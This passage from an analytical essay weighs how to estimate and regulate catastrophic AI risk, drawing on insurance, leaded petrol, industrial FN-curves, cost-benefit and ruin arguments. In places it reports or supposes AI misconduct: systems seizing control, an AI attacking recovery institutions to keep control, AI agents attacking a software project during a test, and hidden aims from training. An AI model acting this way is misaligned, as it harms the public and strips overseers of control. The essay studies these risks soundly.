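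But the data call mainly covers what an attack would cost, not how likely it is, so it gives experience with only half of the estimate that *Dark Speculation* calls for. The estimate depends heavily on likelihood. A $240 billion disaster has an expected cost of $240 million a year if its yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, and $2.4 million if it is 1 in 100,000. Insured losses also leave out much of the harm that would make an AI disaster catastrophic, such as deaths among people without insurance.

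Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriters to be careful because they have money at stake. For the largest disasters, though, the government pays most of the losses above a certain level. The history of cyber insurance is not very encouraging either. It took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers never gained the means to verify their customers' security and make them improve it, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS wants the government to start with a database of AI incidents, because insurers lack basic data on the frequency and size of losses caused by AI.

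A more basic objection is that an AI disaster could be global and set off other disasters, whereas the terrorism scenarios are local. Carpenter and colleagues reply that insurers already assess the kinds of damage that a bioweapon or a huge cyberattack would cause, whether or not AI was involved. They add that terrorism seemed uninsurable in the autumn of 2001, but terrorism insurance now has a thriving market. The first reply is fair for a cyberattack on one country, but much weaker for a loss of human control over AI. The terrorism market shows that companies can sell the insurance with government support, but not that anyone has estimated the risk correctly.

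*Dark Speculation* concedes that without an observed catastrophe there is "no reality check" on the underwriters' figures. It suggests trying the process to see whether it is useless to managers and policymakers. That would test whether the estimates are useful, not whether they are accurate, since even a false estimate could usefully persuade a government to stockpile vaccines. Smaller disasters would allow a stricter test. Insurers could estimate the cost of a three-day cloud failure in advance, and the Treasury could compare their figures with the claims after a real one.

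## Can ordinary harms add up to a catastrophe?

An insurer can price a three-day cloud failure because the failure has a beginning, an end and a list of claims. Similarly, the American state laws count only harm from a single incident. But a long series of modest harms might also ruin a society, even if each one was no worse than an ordinary fraud, layoff or software fault. If so, the line between catastrophic risks and ordinary hazards is much less sharp than it looks.

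### The case of leaded petrol

In an earlier case, American companies began selling petrol in 1923 with a lead additive that made engines run more smoothly. Lead damages children's brains, and car exhaust spread it wherever people drove. Several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and the manufacturer suspended sales the next year. In 1926 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed. Lead from exhaust continued to harm people for decades and did far more damage than the workplace poisonings that had prompted the suspension.

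Childhood exposure to lead, much of it from petrol, did a small amount of harm to each of a great many children. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that it had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 each.

Hardly anyone would notice losing 2.6 points, but a country would. IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3% of people score below 70, a common cut-off for intellectual disability. If everyone loses 2.6 points, the share rises to 3.4%. Among 320 million people, that is roughly 3.5 million more below the cut-off. (In reality some people lost far more than others.)

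Lead also contributes to heart disease. In 2021, when Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, the UN Environment Programme said the worldwide phase-out was preventing more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. This rough figure is about the number of people killed in road crashes each year. At that rate, leaded petrol would take less than nine years to cause more than the 10 million deaths in Bostrom and Ćirković's example.

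The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and the average level of lead in young children's blood fell from about 15 micrograms per decilitre to less than 1. Adults didn't regain their lost IQ points, but later children were mostly spared. Leaded petrol is therefore good evidence that ordinary harms can add up to a global catastrophe, but not that they can add up to an existential one. Greenhouse gases are more worrying in this respect, because much of the carbon dioxide emitted today will still be in the air centuries after emissions stop.

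### Small shocks to fragile societies

For ordinary harms to add up to an existential catastrophe, they would have to destroy society's ability to recover. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) argue in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* that researchers pay too much attention to hazards large enough to kill everyone directly. A minor shock might also bring down a society that is already fragile. In disaster research terms, a small hazard can be enough if vulnerability or exposure is extreme.

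Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some are part of being human, such as the need for food. Some come from neglect, such as the lack of a defence against asteroids. Others come from careless choices. For example, farmers around the world grow the same few staple crops, so one plant disease could threaten harvests everywhere. People also keep some vulnerabilities on purpose. An intelligence service that discovers a flaw in widely used software may keep it secret to attack a rival later.

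They expect AI to add to these weaknesses. Unemployment, automated cyberattacks and propaganda might each be survivable, but together they could make people distrust regulators and make governments less willing to cooperate. The world would then be worse at handling pandemics, climate change and AI itself.

This approach can suggest remedies before anyone knows which hazard will strike. For example, a country that grows more varied crops is safer from many diseases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a remedy can also create new vulnerabilities. They say slow and indirect routes to disaster may be more likely than spectacular ones, but they give no estimate. Every complex society has weaknesses of the kinds they list, and most societies get through most shocks.

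### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies a similar idea to AI. Kasirzadeh calls a risk *decisive* if an abrupt, large-scale event would cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The usual example is a superintelligent system that seizes control. A risk is *accumulative* if smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

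Kasirzadeh's main scenario is set in 2040, after several problems have been growing for years:

- **Manipulation:** Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible.
- **Insecurity:** Criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens.
- **Surveillance and lost trust:** Governments watch their citizens closely, and people censor themselves.
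- **Economic trouble:** Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.
- **Lost rights:** AI systems profile people unfairly, and their victims have little recourse.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. People no longer trust official information, which makes it harder to restore order. Faults in AI systems spread through hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

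This scenario does contain a single enormous event, the attack, which would probably meet the state laws' definition if a frontier model carried it out on its own. Without the earlier harms, the world might have recovered from the blackouts.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how that could work. Let D be the damage to a country's institutions. Each year the country repairs 20% of the damage if there is very little of it, and one percentage point less for each unit of damage, because damaged institutions are worse at making repairs:

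yearly repairs = D × (0.20 − 0.01D)

Repairs reach their maximum of 1 unit a year when D is 10. Damage settles at the level where repairs match new harm, but a large enough shock can raise it so high that repairs never catch up.

| New harm per year | Damage settles at | Sudden shock needed for collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 2.9 | More than 14.1 |
| 0.9 units | 6.8 | More than 6.3 |
| 1 unit | 10 | Any shock |
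| More than 1 unit | Never settles | None |

When yearly harm rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the country doesn't collapse, but the largest shock it can survive shrinks by more than half. If the country always repaired 20% of its damage each year, however much had built up, damage would settle at 4.5 with yearly harm of 0.9, and the country would recover from any shock. So the argument for accumulative risk depends on whether ordinary harms weaken the institutions that repair them.

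Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is much more connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. But those connections also spread vaccines, and most economies recovered within a few years. The scenario includes no reason why the survivors of its wars could never rebuild, so it is more convincing as a path to a global catastrophe than to an existential one.

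### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to catastrophe that needs no trigger. People influence governments and markets by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without them. About 60% of American economic output pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. Governments need taxpayers and officials, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who might refuse to shoot.

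If AI can do most work better and more cheaply, companies and governments will no longer depend on people. Companies will replace their staff because their competitors are doing so, and workers who lose their wages will have less influence over what companies produce. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to please its citizens, as in some oil states today. Automating the police also removes the possibility that officers will refuse orders. All of this can happen without any AI system seeking power or any person planning it.

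The usual checks could make matters worse. Companies that profit from automation can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did. If the state taxes AI and supports the unemployed, people keep an income but come to rely on a government that no longer needs them. The economy might boom throughout. Kulveit and colleagues think people could remain comfortable while losing influence, or eventually be unable to afford necessities because AI businesses have bid up the price of land and energy.

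The weakest step is the assumption that institutions will stop serving people whose work they don't need. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them well, partly because they vote. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still taxes its citizens and that pensioners live among workers whom the state needs. No society has tried to manage without human labour, so it is hard to support or dismiss their prediction.

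### Would people correct course?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues underestimate resistance because they include only feedback that makes the danger worse. People have often fought back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Many workers threatened by AI are skilled professionals who may be better at organising than earlier generations. Europe, China and the United States also have such different institutions that a uniform worldwide loss of influence seems unlikely.

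People will probably resist, but they may not succeed. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect. The writers won limits on AI while studios still needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of leverage. They also think AI surveillance could let a state stop protests before they grow, and that countries that hold back will fall behind competitors. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order, and warns against assuming that societies will escape this trap because they have escaped others.

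Another reply is that slow harms leave time to act. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that a new AI ability has little economic effect until companies have built products, reorganised their work and dealt with regulation. In *AI as Normal Technology*, also published by the Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that resilience matters for diffuse risks too.

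Having time to respond to a harm helps only if people use it. The United States took about 50 years to start phasing out leaded petrol, even though workers had died in the first years of its production. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that institutions can also improve and still fall behind if AI improves faster.

The objection about priorities is harder to answer. If every harm that might weaken society counts as a catastrophic risk, the label can't help a government decide what to do first. Liu and colleagues' examples of vulnerabilities include globalised diets and social norms that favour large families. A 2023 report for the UN's disaster agency suggests a narrower approach. According to *What could go wrong?*, the report aimed to identify hazards that could set off a chain of failures when combined with particular vulnerabilities and exposures.

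An analyst could shorten the long list that remains by asking how each harm would reduce society's ability to repair damage. Widespread credit card fraud would seldom stay on the list, because banks can refund the victims. Widespread forgeries might stay on it if they left voters unable to agree on who had won an election, because elections are one of the main ways to replace a government that is making mistakes.

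### What evidence would help?

Both ordinary damage and dangerous accumulation can produce a rising count of harms, so researchers can't tell them apart by the count alone. Recovery times would be more useful. In the model above, a country with yearly harm of 0.5 units needs about 5 years to repair half the damage from a small shock. At 0.9 units, it needs about 11 years. If damage didn't impair repairs, it would need about 3 years in both cases. Researchers could check, for example, whether towns take longer to recover from each successive round of layoffs, or whether public trust takes longer to return after each scandal. They would have to rule out other causes of slower recovery, which would be difficult because no two shocks are quite alike.

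It would also be a bad sign if harm in one area regularly worsened harm in another, or if attempts to reverse a change began to fail. A company that replaces its accountants with AI can reverse that decision as long as there are accountants to hire. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how well democratic processes still influence outcomes. No single measure is conclusive. For example, workers' share of income could fall while their political power stayed the same. Kulveit and colleagues also don't know where the tipping points are. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that studies which follow the same systems over time might detect a loss of human control before the worst effects, but says the concept first needs a clearer definition.

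Some early data on individuals come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for cases where the AI might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. Severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the people who submit ratings may have changed.

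Users also gave these conversations more approval than average. A company that relied on customer feedback to find this problem might therefore make it worse, which is a small example of a failing repair mechanism. But the study measured the potential for harm in single conversations, mostly without seeing what users did next, so it can't show whether institutions are losing the ability to correct mistakes.

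A test that counts only single incidents can't detect small harms adding up across many incidents, even with a lower threshold. A threshold of one serious injury per incident would have missed nearly all the harm from leaded petrol, because no single car journey noticeably hurt a child. Assessors would have to add up small harms over many years and across all companies, and check whether society was managing to recover from them.

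The European code of practice comes closer, since its list of characteristics includes harms that trigger further harms and harms that are hard to reverse. But under the code, each company assesses its own models, and one company's share of a diffuse harm may look negligible. Grey and Segerie note that responsibility for such risks is spread across many actors. A public body, such as a national statistics office, would be better placed to add up the harm across companies.

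## How much precaution does a catastrophic risk justify?

Two governments could agree that AI has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and still disagree about whether to spend heavily on prevention, ban the technology or carry on. Regulators of nuclear reactors and chemical plants have faced a smaller version of this choice since the 1960s. They have had to decide whether preventing one accident that kills 100 people deserves more effort than preventing 100 accidents that kill one person each.

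### Limits for accidents that kill many people

In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British specialist in reactor safety, proposed judging reactors by a line on a graph that showed how often an accident could be tolerated, given how much radioactive iodine it would release. Later versions used deaths instead of iodine releases, producing the *frequency-number curve*, or FN-curve, which shows how often analysts expect accidents that kill N or more people. A regulator can draw a limit line on the same graph and ask each site to keep its curve below that line.

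In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), calls the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a political judgement about Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames, where ministers decided that the risk to local people was just tolerable after improvements. HSE applies it directly only to major industrial sites, and warns that it may not suit burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

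The limit for "intolerable" risk was also applied flexibly. The regulator later estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded it. In its since-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, HSE told inspectors not to enforce improvements where the only problem was the risk of many deaths at once. Companies could make the cheaper improvements voluntarily.

To turn one point into a line, a regulator has to choose a slope. The usual formula is

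F(N) ≤ C / N^α

where F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, C sets the height of the line and α sets its steepness. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an online engineering textbook, calls a line with α = 1 risk-neutral, because an accident with ten times the deaths has to be ten times rarer. If α is 2, it has to be a hundred times rarer, so the line builds in extra aversion to large accidents. Both lines in this table start from the British limit:

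| Deaths in one accident | Limit per year if α = 1 | Limit per year if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |

The last row is far outside the range the limit was meant for, but it shows how much the slope matters. The withdrawn British guidance used a slope of 1. The Dutch line for industrial sites has a slope of 2 and starts much lower. At 50 deaths, it allows a chance of only 1 in 2.5 million a year, which is 500 times stricter than the British limit. Dutch authorities may still approve a site above the line if they justify the decision.

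TU Delft also describes a Dutch proposal that adds three standard deviations to the average yearly death toll. Risk A, the steady hazard that kills 40,000 people a year, would score about 40,600. Risk B, which kills 40 million people once in a thousand years on average, would score about 3.8 million. B would therefore count as 94 times worse than A, although both have the same expected harm. That is hard to defend unless the extra weight represents damage the death toll leaves out, such as a collapse of public services.

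Regulators haven't settled whether many deaths in one accident should count for more than the same number spread across several. *How safe is safe enough?*, a study of Dutch policy, points out that the limits on industrial risk give extra weight to large accidents, while the cost-benefit analyses for flood defences count every death equally. In Britain, HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, which has been withdrawn, said that decisions about costly safety measures should reflect large numbers of people "being killed in one go". It nevertheless preferred to use the average number of deaths, because research had questioned explicitly giving large accidents extra weight.

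British law also leans towards safety by requiring companies to keep reducing a risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. For risks close to the limit, the guidance mentions a suggested maximum of ten times the value of the benefit. It valued preventing one expected death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so a company might have had to spend up to £16.5 million to prevent one.

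### What is it worth to remove a 1% risk?

Cost-benefit analysis measures lives and money on the same scale. American agencies value a *statistical life* at around $10 million, which isn't the price of any particular person. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists estimate such figures by asking people what they would pay, or by measuring the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs.

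Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applied this value to AI. Removing a 1% risk of death is worth

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person

which is more than a year of American economic output per person, about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it would be $5,000 a year, or about 6% of output. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of output during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

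The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, but spending might remove only part of it. In Jones's central case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone within ten years. Spending a full year of national output would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount could remove more than half. Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8% of output every year for the decade. Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions, optimal spending averaged 8.1%, and in a third of them it was zero.

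These percentages look much too high given the model's own assumptions. In the central case, each person would pay about $134,000 over the decade to lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000. The March 2025 draft seems to mix units, counting spending in decades of income and the value of life in years of income.

The $100,000 figure doesn't depend on the model and allows a simpler test. Spending 1% of output for ten years would cost each American about $8,500, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points, about a twelfth of a 1% risk. Nobody has measured whether AI safety spending on that scale could achieve that reduction.

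Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, started from a list of things a government could buy. It includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that it would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, or five in nine of the world's population. For the United States, the calculation is:

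- Expected lives saved: 0.055% × 330 million = 181,500
- Value at $7 million each, the low end of the official range: $1.27 trillion
- Value today, if the benefit comes after ten years and the discount rate is 7% a year: $646 billion

The package passes the test even if we assume a low value of life and a high discount rate, and its benefits would still match its costs if it cut the risk by only 0.06 percentage points. But the assumed cut of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This claim isn't evidence, though it seems plausible to many people.

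The case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it can rest on experience. A pandemic as bad as COVID-19 happens about once a century, and COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than these measures would cost. AI safety and governance would take up to $10 billion of the package. At $10 million per life, that spending would pay for itself if it prevented 1,000 expected deaths, or cut each American's risk of death by about 1 in 330,000.

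None of these calculations counts future generations or gives extra weight to deaths that happen together. Shulman and Thornley think leaving future generations out is an advantage. They argue that a government that gave full weight to everyone who might ever live would have to demand extreme sacrifices from today's voters for tiny reductions in risk, and would soon lose their support.

Cost-benefit analysis can also justify taking a risk. Jones found in 2024 that if AI made people live longer, it could be worth accepting a fairly large one-time risk of extinction. The case for accepting a high risk is weaker in an extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, which allows for economic growth without advanced AI.

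### Do small risks of ruin add up?

Nassim Taleb and four colleagues argued in 2014 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when the possible loss is *ruin*, meaning harm that nobody can recover from. A gambler with a favourable bet can afford to lose now and then, but not to lose everything, because then there are no more bets. If each risk has a probability p of ruin, the chance of ruin after n independent risks is

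1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each risk has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63% after 1,000 risks and more than 99% after 5,000. They concluded that society should refuse such risks even when each one looks small. For harm that stays local, such as an explosion at one factory, they accepted weighing costs against benefits in the ordinary way. HSE similarly accepts that society may reject a hazard because its consequences are "too extreme", however unlikely they are.

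The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release had an independent 2% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or slightly less than half.

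Adding up the risk from repeated releases this way assumes that the risks are independent and that they stay the same size. If the danger comes mainly from one unknown fact, such as whether a common training method gives models hidden aims, then the releases share much of their risk and the total is lower. The total is also limited if the risk falls quickly enough. If the first release had a 1% chance of causing extinction and each later one had half the chance of the one before, the total could never exceed 2%. The argument therefore shows that a society can't keep taking the same risk indefinitely, but it doesn't prove that any first step is too dangerous. AI developers may find it especially hard to lower the risk each time because each model is usually more capable than the last.

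The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precaution has risks too. Banning a new kind of AI might prevent one disaster but delay a vaccine that would have stopped another, so a rule against taking any serious risk would forbid both the technology and the ban. Sunstein accepts a narrower rule for catastrophes. When nobody can put a probability on the worst outcomes, a regulator may choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, after considering its costs and the dangers it would create.

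Even this narrower rule can fail for AI. Aaronson defends the 2% limit partly because other threats could wipe out humanity and advanced AI might save us from them. If extinction is the worst outcome whether or not companies build advanced AI, the rule doesn't favor either choice, and somebody still has to estimate probabilities.

The comparison is easier for a delay than for a permanent ban. Toby Ord's estimates, which Shulman and Thornley use, put the existential risk from nuclear war and engineered pandemics at about 3% over a century, or roughly 0.03% a year. Even if advanced AI would remove all of that risk at once, waiting a year for it would add only about 0.03 percentage points of risk. A one-year delay that reduced the risk from AI by more than that would lower total existential risk. Many people could still die of diseases that AI would have cured in the meantime, and the delay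 would achieve little if less careful developers carried on.

### Who gets to accept the risk?

Häggström asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a drawbridge begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström thinks a company deciding whether to release a powerful new model has even more reason to hold back than the driver, because nobody knows the probability of disaster, billions of lives are at stake, and the company, unlike the driver, hasn't asked the people it would put at risk.

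Refusing is easy in the example because crossing the bridge saves only five minutes. If a passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital was on the other side, a 1% risk might be worth taking. Some people think AI's medical benefits will be on that scale. Häggström accepts that a new model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but argues that the possible harm is still many orders of magnitude greater. Even in the medical emergency, the driver ought to ask the passengers, and their answer might depend on which of them was ill.

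Asking everyone on Earth to consent to a risk is much harder than asking one patient. If each person had a veto, as patients do over their own treatment, nobody could build anything that affected many people. Without a veto, some people will face risks they never agreed to. Häggström therefore concludes that medical consent is a poor model for large engineering projects, and calls for democratic consent instead. This would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and in August 2025 Häggström saw none of this. Even such an election would bind only one country, while an AI catastrophe could kill people in every country.

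Safety regulators usually set stricter limits for risks that people haven't consented to. HSE suggests a maximum risk of death of 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, but 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. TU Delft describes a Dutch scheme with a much wider gap. It accepts a yearly risk of 1 in 100 for mountain climbers, who choose the danger and enjoy it, but only 1 in a million for people who live near a factory and get nothing from it. The scheme bases these limits on accident statistics, assuming that people accept the risks they live with, though some may not have known about the risk or may have been unable to move away.

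Shulman and Thornley use published estimates to put an American's chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster at about 1% over the next decade. That is roughly 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the British limit for an imposed risk. By Ord's estimates, more than half of the combined risk comes from AI.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, want governments to rely mainly on *resilience*, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, which would leave time to adapt. For example, after automated trading contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced rules that pause trading when prices move too sharply. The regulators did not have to ban trading programs or know the probability of the next crash.

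Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that drastic measures would do harm if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. Letting only a few companies build advanced models would concentrate power in those companies, and one failure could affect everyone who relied on them. Vaccines, secure software and better hospitals are useful however dangerous AI proves to be. Much of Shulman and Thornley's package consists of measures like these, which a government could support whether or not it expected AI to cause a catastrophe.

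But Narayanan and Kapoor describe their forecast as the median outcome and don't attach probabilities to it. A median forecast is a sensible basis for most planning, but catastrophic risk concerns outcomes far from the median. Their forecast could be right about the most likely future and still leave a 5% chance of extinction. They also expect the risks to come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. The July 2026 incident, in which AI agents attacked a real software project during a test, is evidence against relying too heavily on that expectation.

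Resilience can probably do a great deal against cyberattacks and natural pandemics, where people survive to make repairs, but much less against a permanent loss of human control. More vaccines would not restore that control, and an AI system could try to keep control by attacking the institutions that people were counting on to recover. A government that relied on resilience would therefore still have to decide how large a risk of an unrecoverable disaster to allow.

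### How safe is "safe"?

People who worry about the same disaster can mean very different things by "safe". In *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (posting as So8res, 2022) calls an artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe if deploying it carries no more than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. AGI means AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's.

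Soares meant the definition as an engineering milestone for an AGI powerful enough to protect the world from other dangerous AI, not as a recommendation that anyone accept those odds. Soares thinks that a team that could get such a system down to a 50% risk would have solved most of the problem, and could then reduce the risk much further. This is a guess about how the research would go, and the last part of a safety problem is often the hardest. The label is also likely to mislead anyone who doesn't know the reasoning behind it.

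One reader asked Soares whether the 50% described the AGI's real chance of killing people or just the observer's ignorance. The answer affects what a developer should do, because more testing before release could show whether the system is deadly if that is already determined, but not if it depends on events after release that nobody can predict.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, wants proof from AI companies that they can keep the yearly risk of losing control below one in 100 million. He compares this to the requirements for nuclear reactors. The table shows how many deaths to expect if the risk were exactly at each limit:

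| Standard | Highest risk it allows | Expected deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| British limit for one industrial site | 1 in 5,000 a year of killing 50 or more | At least 0.01 a year |
| Russell's limit for losing control of AI | 1 in 100 million a year | 80 a year, if everyone would die |
| Aaronson's limit for AI development | 2% chance of extinction | 160 million |
| Soares's definition of a safe AGI | 50% chance of killing over a billion | More than 500 million |

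The limits cover different periods and events, but that explains little of the gap. At Russell's limit, the risk would take about two million years to add up to Aaronson's 2%.

No company could prove from experience that it met Russell's standard, since the 3/n rule would require 300 million years without a loss of control. Reactor engineers support such tiny figures by calculating how often pumps, valves and backup systems fail. Developers don't understand how large AI models work internally well enough to do the same. Enforcing the standard now would therefore probably stop development of the most powerful systems until researchers found a better method. Soares would also like AI progress to slow down, but doubts anyone will be able to prove much about such systems.

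### When is a probability small enough to ignore?

Some risks of catastrophe are too small to matter. Häggström gives the example of a probability of 10⁻³⁰, and thinks a person is more likely than that to set off a global disaster by crossing a street. A driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914, for example, helped start the First World War. Nobody can take such possibilities into account, and crossing the street might just as easily prevent a disaster as cause one.

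A one-in-a-million chance is much harder to dismiss, because a model with that chance of killing all 8 billion people would kill 8,000 on average. Häggström takes this number very seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because the calculation multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous harm. The reasoning resembles the philosopher Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. If stakes can be as large as anyone likes, people can justify almost any demand this way. For example, counting the 10¹⁶ future people in Bostrom's estimate would raise the expected toll from 8,000 to 10 billion.

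The problem is less severe if the calculation counts only people alive today, because the possible harm then has an upper limit. At $10 million per life, removing a one-in-a-million chance of death is worth $10 to each American, or $3.3 billion for the whole country. Removing a one-in-a-billion chance is worth one cent each, or $3.3 million. A government could compare these values with what each precaution costs, and fewer precautions would be worth buying as the probability fell. It wouldn't need to choose a probability below which it ignored every risk.

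As a rough cut-off, HSE regards a risk of death below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable, because people already face an average risk of about one in 100 a year from all causes. But this guideline is for one person's risk, and HSE separately judges accidents that could kill many people.

The published estimates for AI are well above even that level. The superforecasters' median of about 0.4% for extinction by 2100 is roughly 1 in 19,000 a year. That falls in the range HSE calls tolerable for an individual, where people accept a risk for its benefits as long as it is kept as low as reasonably practicable. The AI experts' median of 3% is about 1 in 2,600 a year, which would be unacceptable for a risk imposed on the public.

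These estimates could all be badly wrong, as their poor record on AI progress suggests. That is a good reason to distrust the exact figures, but not to assume the risk is small, because the true probability could be higher as well as lower. Someone would need a positive reason to think the risk was tiny before ignoring it as Häggström's street-crosser does.

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb considered whether it might ignite the atmosphere. Their calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but they recommended more work in their report because the argument was complex and they had few experiments to check it against. The test went ahead in July 1945, and scientists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire. AI developers have no comparable calculation for the risk of losing control of their systems.
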